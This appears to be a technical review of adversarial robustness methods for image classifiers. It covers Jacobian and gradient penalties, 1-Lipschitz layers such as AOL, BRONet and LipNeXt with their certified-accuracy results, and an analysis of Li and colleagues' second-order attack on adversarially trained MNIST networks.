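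Trained networks show a milder version of this. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on MNIST at the original images and at images perturbed by DeepFool. The penalty, which was applied at the original images, reduced the norm there from 0.14 to 0.0315. At the perturbed images the norm fell from 0.188 to 0.055, a proportionally smaller drop.

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far from an image the Jacobian still accurately predicts changes in a network's output. They studied encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for a classifier or another system to use. They moved each image in random directions and compared the change in the features with the change the Jacobian predicted. For seven encoders trained without adversarial examples, the median distance at which the two differed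 by more than 10%, in size or direction, ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels. One grey level is an average (root-mean-square) change of 1/255 per pixel value. Common attack budgets allow changes of 4 or 8 grey levels.

Past that distance, the features at first moved further than predicted. The median squared change peaked at 1.3 to 8 times the prediction, depending on the encoder. But in the direction where the Jacobian is steepest, the features moved much less than predicted. The Jacobian at the image therefore does not reliably bound the response from above or below.

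Making the Jacobian smaller did not make its predictions accurate over a longer distance. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested this on networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.03 to 5. Over this range, the median squared response predicted by the Jacobian fell by a factor of about 1,700, but the distance at which the prediction failed stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels. The peak ratio of actual to predicted squared response grew from 2.6 to 658. Combining these medians suggests, very roughly, that the squared response at the peak fell by a factor of seven. The networks became less sensitive, but by far less than their Jacobians at the images would suggest. This is indirect evidence about a Jacobian penalty, because the experiment used adversarial training instead.

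### The penalty as a defence

Jakubovitz and Giryes tested empirically whether the penalty makes attacks harder, which is a separate question from whether it makes a network provably robust. They added the penalty in a second phase of training, after the network had reached high accuracy, and measured the perturbation that DeepFool needed as a share of the image's ℓ2 norm. The average rose from 20.7% to 34.2% on MNIST and from 1.21% to 3.42% on CIFAR-10. Adding perturbed images to the training set raised the CIFAR-10 average only to 1.23% without the penalty, but to 6.03% with it. They also tried penalising the Jacobian at perturbed images and at points where it was largest, which seems closer to what a certificate needs, but penalising it at the original images worked best.

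Their other attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step that changes every coordinate by the same amount, and a method that changes one pixel at a time. They did not run PGD. FGSM relies entirely on the gradient at the original image, and DeepFool starts from it, so the penalty directly alters the slopes that both attacks use. When Szymkowiak and colleagues ran DeepFool on four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, its first step, which would always succeed on a linear classifier, changed the label of only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images. DeepFool can correct its error by repeating the step, while FGSM stops after one.

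Hoffman and colleagues tested the penalty against stronger attacks. On MNIST, it reduced the Jacobian's Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 without lowering accuracy. The network then withstood PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, better than an adversarially trained network did. The comparison favoured the penalty, because the adversarial training used only single FGSM steps of at most 0.01, while PGD could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

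On CIFAR-10, the penalty again helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but when Hoffman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, the PGD results were mixed at high attack strengths. They suspected that PGD was overestimating the distance to the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini–Wagner attack also failed on some images, however large a perturbation it was allowed. An attacker who can make perturbations of any size can replace an image with one from another class, so these failures were due to the attack, which they had not carefully tuned, rather than the network's robustness.

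A recent comparison found smaller benefits. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) trained the same network with several Jacobian penalties on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Accuracy under PGD was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius penalty and 14.5% with their own, which targets the single pixel value with the greatest combined effect on the logits. Under FGSM, the Frobenius penalty slightly lowered accuracy, from 24.4% to 23.5%. Their PGD attack took only two steps, so the PGD figures probably overstate robustness.

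Too strong a penalty can make a network perform worse. Near any input, a ReLU network computes Jx + b, where J is the Jacobian and the offset b depends on the region the input lies in. If J is zero, the decision depends only on b. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) shows that weight decay limits how far the offset can separate two classes, and reports that classifiers with a zero Jacobian perform worse.

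### Under a standard set of attacks

The best results for this family of methods come from penalising the gradient of the loss instead of the whole Jacobian. If the loss were linear, an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε could raise it by at most ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute slopes. Adding this amount to the training loss therefore imitates adversarial training without searching for perturbations. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, prove that the loss with an ℓ1 Jacobian penalty is approximately an upper bound on the loss under ℓ∞ attack, but a certificate would need the bound to hold exactly.

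Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained an image transformer on ImageNet with this gradient penalty. They tested it with AutoAttack, which, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts, has become a standard test. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per batch |
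|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty came within five points of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. The difference was 0.42 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and grew with the budget, as one would expect of a method that uses slopes only at the original images.

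Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this largely to the ReLU. They trained a residual network with the same penalty and different nonlinear functions. With ReLUs, its accuracy was only 6.82% under AutoAttack and 16.94% on clean images. With GeLUs, which resemble ReLUs but have no sharp corner, it reached 30.00% under AutoAttack and 60.34% on clean images. Adversarial training worked about equally well with either function. They argue that the slopes of a ReLU network jump from one linear piece to the next, so gradient descent cannot reliably reduce them. Smoothness may also make the slope at an image a better guide to the network's behaviour nearby, which is the motivation for penalising curvature directly.

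Similar results are possible without penalising the size of the gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in each image instead, and it kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The 51.58% is far better evidence than a DeepFool distance, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran standard checks for gradient masking. It is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and they note that AutoAttack does not certify robustness. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence also did well against AutoAttack, until attacks designed for that defence broke it. Nothing suggests that this network would fail in the same way, since it is smooth and has no random steps, but the penalty provides no lower bound on robust accuracy that would rule this out.

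## How are networks built so that margin certificates are useful?

A Jacobian penalty lowers the slopes at the training images but does not bound them elsewhere. A useful certificate needs both a bound that holds everywhere and score gaps that are large compared with it. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer residual network gave a CIFAR-10 image a score gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. Even a perfect bound could not certify a larger radius than that, and multiplying the layers' norms would certify far less. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 (a 1-Lipschitz network) certified a radius of about 0.24 for a CIFAR-10 image, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

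### Putting the bound into the loss

One remedy keeps the ordinary layers and includes the bound in the training loss. In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate the constant L from the layers' norms during training and compute the loss as if the true class's score were lower by √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius they want to certify. The loss is then low only if the true class's score exceeds every other score by more than that amount. Training can achieve this by widening the gap or by lowering L.

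GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an artificial class instead. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the extra class's score is the second-highest original score plus √2·L·ε, so it is the top score exactly when the prediction has no certificate at radius ε. Suppose L is 1 and the two highest original scores are 3.0 and 2.6. At ε = 0.2 the extra class scores 2.88, below 3.0, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.3 it scores 3.02, so the prediction is not certified. Training with the usual loss on all the classes, including the extra one, rewards predictions that are both correct and certified. A later loss called EMMA adjusts the required gap to whichever competing class is closest for each image. LiResNet, a residual network that later papers use as a baseline, combines EMMA with a penalty on the layers' estimated norms.

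The Lipschitz constraint has to act during training, while the weights can still adapt to it. Dividing a finished network's scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz, but it also divides every gap between scores by L, so no certified radius changes. Dividing each layer's weights separately after training also works badly. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) explains that the outputs then cover too small a range to fit the data.

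### Layers that never stretch a vector

The other remedy is to build every layer so that its own Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The product of these constants is then at most 1 too, whatever the trained weights are, and the certified radius is the score gap divided by √2. If one run of the network gives a score gap of 0.4, the radius is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.283, just over 72/255. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require gaps of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. These perturbations are small. An ℓ2 change of 108/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each colour value by about two grey levels.

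Spectral normalisation, the simplest construction, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This controls only the direction that the layer stretches most. Consider again a layer that triples the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by one that does the reverse. After normalisation, each layer preserves one coordinate and shrinks the other to a sixth, so the pair shrinks every vector to a sixth of its length. The Lipschitz bound is still 1, which makes the certificate six times too small. Ten such pairs would shrink a signal by a factor of about 60 million. Gradients shrink in the same way as they pass back through the network, so the early layers barely learn. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies 1-Lipschitz design to object detection, therefore keeps all of a layer's singular values close to 1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a particular set of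 perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm.

In an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects vectors, every singular value is exactly 1. The difficulty is to keep the weights orthogonal while gradient descent changes them. A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix brings them close but gives no strict bound. Most methods let training adjust a free matrix θ and compute an orthogonal matrix W from it. The Cayley transform, for example, forms A = θ − θᵀ and sets

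W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Any other value of θ in place of 0.5 also gives an orthogonal matrix, so W stays orthogonal after every training step.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal grid of weights does not make the whole layer orthogonal. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, and the layer is orthogonal when all of these matrices are. This method requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, during both training and prediction.

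The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert rescales the columns of an unconstrained matrix P so that the resulting matrix lengthens no vector, without using a matrix inverse or a Fourier transform. It divides column i by √rᵢ, where rᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP, the matrix of inner products between the columns. For any vector w, the squared length of Pw is the sum of (PᵀP)ᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all i and j. Since |wᵢwⱼ| is at most (wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2 and PᵀP is symmetric, this sum is at most the sum of rᵢwᵢ² over all i. Dividing column i by √rᵢ has the same effect as replacing wᵢ with wᵢ/√rᵢ, which reduces the bound to the sum of wᵢ², the squared length of w.

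For the matrix that triples one coordinate and halves the other, the row totals are 9 and 0.25, and AOL returns the identity matrix. Spectral normalisation would have multiplied the second coordinate by a sixth. AOL does less well when the columns are not perpendicular. For columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the totals are 2 and 3, and the rescaled matrix preserves length in one direction but shrinks the perpendicular direction to 0.41 of its length. According to Prach and Lampert, this is why training with AOL produces nearly orthogonal weights. Other weights reduce the range of the outputs, which raises the loss.

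Shortcut connections seem to rule out a bound of 1, since each one can double it. The convex potential layer (CPL) solves this by subtracting a carefully scaled block from its input instead of adding one:

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

In one dimension, with θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), whose slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. In more dimensions, the Jacobian is the identity minus twice a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The Jacobian's eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

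*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) derives spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL from one algebraic condition. It also introduces SLL, a layer that replaces CPL's single divisor ‖θ‖² with a separate one for each hidden unit, computed much as in AOL. SLL subtracts a term from its input, so its input and output must have the same size. To meet this requirement, *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) pads the network's input with zeros up to the width of the layers.

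### Why ReLU wastes gradient

ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. If the gradient is spread evenly over a layer's units and half of them are off, its length falls to 71% of the original after one such layer and 3% after ten. Larger weights would normally make up for this, but the weights in a 1-Lipschitz network cannot increase the gradient's length.

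Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 restricts what a ReLU network can compute. For example, |x| has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Mapping x to the pair (x, −x) stretches distances by √2, and adding the two ReLU outputs can stretch them by another √2, so the product of the layer bounds is 2. If each layer is limited to 1, the same construction gives only |x|/2.

The usual replacement, MaxMin, takes units in pairs and outputs the larger value first. It only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's norm. For example, it maps (x, −x)/√2 to (|x|, −|x|)/√2. Subtracting the second entry from the first and dividing by √2 then gives exactly |x|, and no step has a norm above 1. GroupSort does the same with larger groups.

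ReLU can do as well in a residual layer, because x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

With two classes, a network can output a single score F that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If F is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 around the decision boundary, then near the boundary F equals the signed distance to it. Networks designed to have this property are called signed distance classifiers, and their certificates are exact wherever F equals that distance. For example, if the boundary is the unit circle around the origin, the score ‖x‖ − 1 at the point (2, 0) is 1, which is the true distance to the circle. Halving the score gives the same decisions and keeps it 1-Lipschitz,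 but certifies only 0.5 at that point.

### Training for large gaps

A 1-Lipschitz network can still classify correctly by tiny gaps and certify almost nothing. An ordinary network can widen all its gaps by enlarging its weights, but in a 1-Lipschitz network the gaps compete with one another. If the network puts x and x′ in different classes, then

gap(x) + gap(x′) ≤ √2 · ‖x − x′‖.

The difference between the two classes' scores must change sign between x and x′, but it can change by at most √2 per unit of distance. This limits the available margin, and the loss determines how it is divided.

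Prach and Lampert use two settings to control how far training widens the gap between the true class's score and the others. The first is an offset, subtracted from the true class's score as in Lipschitz-margin training, which sets a minimum gap. The second is a temperature that divides all the scores before the softmax. With two classes and a gap of 0.4, the correct class gets a probability of 98% at temperature 0.1 but only 60% at temperature 1. At the low temperature, the loss is already close to zero, so training concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong. At the high temperature, training keeps widening the gap, which raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on clean images.

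*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduces an image's weight in the loss once its gap is large enough, which leaves room for larger gaps on other images. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss, 0.258 with the ordinary loss, and 0.275 with a loss that keeps rewarding larger gaps without limit.

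They justify the design with a theorem that a network's limited capacity sets a lower bound on its margin loss, which lies between 0 and 1. The theorem gives the design little support. Their estimate of capacity is proportional to the average length of the input vectors, and a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 27.7. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a target gap of 0.4, the resulting bound is far below zero, so it doesn't rule out any possible value of the loss. The inequality for pairs of images is a better reason to expect competition between gaps.

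### From AOL to LipNeXt

The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Lai and colleagues and from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Some networks also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. Clean accuracy comes first, followed by certified accuracy at the three radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
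| SLL (2023) | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
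| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL and SLL are now mainly of historical interest, but AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks that used no generated images. In exchange, its clean accuracy is 9 to 14 points below that of LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt without generated images.

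BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, builds its orthogonal matrices as reflections, W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses every direction that V's columns span and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) as it is. Some earlier methods compute an orthogonal matrix through a series or repeated approximation, and stopping too soon can leave a layer that slightly stretches its input. The reflection formula avoids this problem, and a narrow V keeps the matrix to be inverted small. A single reflection layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, so the network stacks many of them. BRONet still needs Fourier transforms in each convolution because it applies the formula separately at each frequency.

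On ImageNet, a BRONet with 86 million parameters reached 49.3% clean accuracy and 37.6% certified accuracy at 36/255. Adding two million generated images to the training set raised these to 52.3% and 40.7%.

In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues do without the free matrix. They start with orthogonal weights and multiply them by a small rotation at each training step, which keeps them orthogonal. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, but for small steps the first few terms of its series are accurate enough. In two dimensions, using I + A + A²/2 for a rotation of 0.03 radians lengthens a vector by only about one part in ten million. These errors build up over many steps, so after each pass through the training data the optimiser replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

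LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Each layer shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one pixel in each of four directions, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift. Removing the shift lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from neighbouring pixels.

Hu and colleagues motivate the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions on an image that wraps around. The theorem states that such a convolution preserves all distances only if its grid of weights has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. The published proof has a gap, because it assumes without justification that an inequality holds with equality. The theorem fails on an image three pixels wide, where a row of weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserves all distances. It does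 hold when the image is large enough that the grid does not meet itself around the edge, which for a 3 × 3 grid means at least five pixels in each dimension. The certificates do not depend on the theorem, since a shift preserves distances.

These choices make much larger networks practical. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters, trained without generated images, reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Its certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained without generated images, but only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with them, and LipNeXt is about 23 times as large. The advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images and LiResNet certified 14.2%.

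None of these networks uses attention, the central operation in transformers. Attention weights parts of the input by products of the input with itself, so its slope has no upper limit over the whole input space. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What holds clean accuracy down?

The largest LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10, which is no longer low. On ImageNet, the best clean accuracy is 57.0%, which is 27 points below the ordinarily trained transformer in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments. The proposed explanations for the gap are limited expressiveness, the loss function and a shortage of data.

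The signed distance shows that a Lipschitz bound does not by itself prevent accurate decisions, but it is not known how closely a network of practical size can approximate such a function. The approximation theorems cover networks with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of none for several outputs. Experiments suggest that network size limited accuracy on ImageNet. On a subset of 400 classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not improve certified accuracy.

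The type of 1-Lipschitz layer seems to matter less. Lai and colleagues tested seven types in the same overall design, with the same loss and generated images, though memory limits forced some versions to have fewer layers. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 52.2% to 54.5%. SLL, which had 73.3% clean accuracy in its original network, reached 85.6% in this one.

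*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the role of the loss. It compared networks trained with different fixed Lipschitz constants and found that one with L = 1 was much less accurate than one with L ≈ 32. Both networks could have learned the same decisions, because multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by 32 changes neither its decisions nor its certified radii. But the loss treated their scores differently, because raising L has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Changing the scale also changes the course of training, so the loss may not account for the whole difference in accuracy. *LiST* adjusts L automatically. After each pass through the training data, it looks for the temperature that would best match the network's predicted probabilities to its actual accuracy, and divides L by it.

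On ImageNet, the same two-billion-parameter LipNeXt design had 57.0% clean accuracy when Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 36/255, and 41.0% when they trained it for a radius of 1. Part of the low clean accuracy therefore comes from training for larger certificates.

For CIFAR-10, the strongest evidence is for adding training data. Adding generated images raised LiResNet's clean accuracy by 6 points and its certified accuracy at 108/255 by about 10, far more than changing the layers did. Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert later measured a gain of about five points of certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set, so steady gains at that rate would soon require enormous training sets.

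The effect of network size also depends on the training data. Without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images stops carrying over to new ones. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised all four figures in the table, but clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 by only 0.9. At that size, the difficulty on CIFAR-10 is more in achieving a wide enough gap than in classifying images correctly.

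### Refusing inputs instead of certifying them

Most classifiers in use were not built with any of these layers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, leave such a classifier unchanged and add a detector that refuses suspicious inputs. They start from the same inequality for pairs of images. If an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε to a point x̂ in another class, then

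gap(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − gap(x).

The clean image's gap is unknown when x̂ arrives, so a safe detector must treat that gap as zero. If it rejects every input whose gap is at most √2·L·ε, it catches every successful perturbation of size at most ε, but it also rejects clean images close to the boundary.

When L is known, this is equivalent to the ordinary certificate, since a gap below √2·L·ε means a certified radius below ε. On a 1-Lipschitz network with ε = 0.1, Zhang and colleagues report that their detector refused 10.5% of clean images, while a rule based on the network's own certified radius refused 22.0%. If both rules used the same constant, they would refuse the same images, so the inequality cannot explain the difference.

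An ordinary pretrained classifier has no useful global L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value by attacking the incoming input and measuring how far its gap falls. A second version of the detector also searches nearby for a point with a larger gap and measures from there. The guarantee holds only if the estimate is large enough for the specific pair of clean and perturbed images. Researchers can check this for perturbed images they made, but a defender can't check it without the clean image.

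On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, both detectors refused every perturbed image in the main test, and the condition for the guarantee held for about 75% of those images. The detectors also refused about 30% of clean images, and this rose to about 93% at ε = 0.5, which would make the classifier almost useless. Results were better with an ImageNet transformer at ε = 0.1, where the second version of the detector refused every perturbed image and only 3.6% of clean ones, and the condition held for 63% of the perturbed images.

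However, the share that meets the condition depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues designed an attack against their own detectors, the share fell to about 9% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, although the detectors still refused every perturbed image. A more thorough estimate of the local constant raised the share to 98% for one detector and 78% for the other, but it required more computation and led the detectors to refuse more clean images.

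## What did the second-order attack of Li et al. show about adversarial training?

Adversarial training is the obvious alternative to a 1-Lipschitz network because it needs no special layers, but it gives no guarantee against perturbations that the training attack missed. In the best-known early example, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel and measured 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack of that size. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around an image, it kept ending at similar loss values, so they concluded that a network that resists PGD should resist any attack that relies on first derivatives. They also reported good accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size 4.5, although they had trained the network only on ℓ∞ perturbations.

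Li and colleagues refuted the ℓ2 claim. Their attack cut the accuracy of such networks from above 90% to almost zero. They attributed its success to second derivatives, but neither the derivation nor the experiments establish that.

### One paper that became two

The first version, from September 2018, used the attack to motivate the certificate, on the grounds that if a new attack could break the leading defence, one could also break any other defence without a proof.

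The attack and the certificate appeared in separate papers in 2019. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presented the attack at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and tested it on more defences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* presented the certificate at the NeurIPS conference the same year.

### How the attack works

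Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst points it can find near each training image. Li and colleagues argue that this tends to make the loss flat around the image, so that its gradient there is close to zero and gives PGD little to follow. For a small perturbation r, the Taylor expansion of the loss L is

L(x + r) − L(x) ≈ ∇L(x)·r + ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian of the loss at x. If the gradient is zero, only ½ rᵀHr remains. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one along H's top eigenvector makes this term largest. With eigenvalues 10 and 1, for example, a perturbation of length 1 raises the loss by 5 along the first eigenvector and by 0.5 along the second.

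Computing the eigenvectors exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of pixels. Li and colleagues instead apply power iteration to H, starting from a random vector d. They don't need H itself, because the difference between two gradients approximates the product:

Hd ≈ (∇L(x + ξd) − ∇L(x)) / ξ,

where ξ is a small step size. They take a single step of power iteration and drop ∇L(x), which they have assumed to be zero. The direction of attack is then simply the gradient at a randomly shifted point. To make it less random, they average over Gaussian noise:

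g = E[∇L(x + d)], with d drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Each step of the attack moves the image a fixed distance along g. The rest works as in PGD.

### Averaging removes the curvature

Each shortcut makes the attack's direction a worse approximation of the top eigenvector. One step of power iteration is rarely enough in high dimensions. Suppose H for a 784-pixel MNIST image has one eigenvalue of 10 and 783 eigenvalues of 1. A typical random vector is almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector, and after one multiplication by H it is still about 70 degrees away.

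Dropping ∇L(x) is safe only where it is zero. Li and colleagues took the approximation from a training method by Miyato and colleagues, which applies it to a measure of how far the network's prediction has moved from its starting point. That measure has its minimum at the starting point, so its gradient there is zero. The classification loss need not have a minimum there, and where its gradient is not zero, a small enough shift returns the ordinary gradient.

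The averaging is a more serious problem because it cancels the Hessian term. Close to x, the gradient at the shifted point is approximately ∇L(x) + Hd. The noise is as likely to be −d as d, so E[Hd] = H·E[d] = 0, which leaves only ∇L(x) and the effect of third and higher derivatives. g is exactly the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of L over noisy copies of the image. The first version of the paper points out that the attack is therefore equivalent to the averaging that others had used against randomised defences, although the networks attacked here have no randomness.

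Two one-dimensional examples show how little the attack depends on curvature:

- Let the loss be t² and start at t = 0. The gradient is zero and the curvature is positive, exactly as the derivation assumes. But the gradients at d and −d are 2d and −2d, so the average is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.
- Let the loss be max(0, t − 0.3) and start at t = 0. The gradient and the curvature are both zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 lands beyond the bend about 16% of the time, so the average gradient is 0.16 and points the right way.

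The attack averages over a limited number of noise draws, so the Hd terms don't cancel completely. Because the attack rescales g to a fixed length, the small remainder could still determine its direction where the true gradient is tiny. Drawing the noise in opposite pairs would cancel Hd exactly, and comparing this with ordinary draws would show whether the remainder matters. The workshop paper does not make this comparison.

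Even an exact eigenvector might not help much. The logits of a ReLU network are linear around almost every input, so the loss gets its curvature only from the softmax and the logarithm. With two classes, let p be the probability of the correct class and w the gradient of the correct logit minus the other. The gradient of the loss is then −(1 − p)w and its Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. Both vanish as p approaches 1, and the Hessian's top eigenvector lies along w, as does the gradient. With ten classes the two directions can differ, but a ReLU that is inactive at the input still affects neither.

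*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) uses the linearity directly. Its attack picks a region near the best perturbation found so far, computes the smallest successful perturbation within that region, and then moves to another region. The attack doesn't use curvature, but it too showed that established attacks had overestimated robustness.

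### What happened on MNIST

The table gives the workshop paper's main results for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 4.0 and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. Ensemble training uses some perturbed images generated from other, previously trained networks.

| Training method and norm | Clean | ℓ2 PGD | ℓ2 new attack | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ∞ new attack |
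|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 98.8% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 99.5% | 91.7% | 3.2% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Madry and colleagues, ℓ2 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, ℓ2 | 99.4% | 91.7% | 81.7% | 19.7% | 16.9% |
| Madry and colleagues, both | 98.7% | 73.2% | 18.3% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| TRADES, both | 99.4% | 90.4% | 84.2% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| Ensemble, ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 65.3% | 65.8% | 90.2% | 88.9% |

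The networks trained on ℓ∞ perturbations withstood both kinds of ℓ∞ attack, so the training worked as intended, but it never covered large ℓ2 perturbations. If no pixel may change by more than 0.3, an ℓ2 perturbation is guaranteed to stay within that limit only if its size is 0.3 or less. An ℓ2 budget of 4.0 is enough to turn 16 black pixels white. The networks' failure against such perturbations is less surprising than PGD's failure to find them.

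A perturbation of size 4.0 is also easy to see. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on TRADES with a limit of 2.0, and accuracy was 41.04%.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues had already found the weakness without using second derivatives. They tested Madry and colleagues' network with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, using only the network's decisions. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under repeated gradient steps but 37% under the Boundary Attack. The median perturbation needed to cause a misclassification was 1.4, while Madry and colleagues' PGD results had implied more than 5.

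The first version of Li and colleagues' paper reports that the adversarially trained network did worse under their second-order attack than an ordinary network. Schott and colleagues, who combined many attacks, found that the adversarially trained network did better, with 35% accuracy against perturbations of size 1.5, compared with 8% for an ordinary network.

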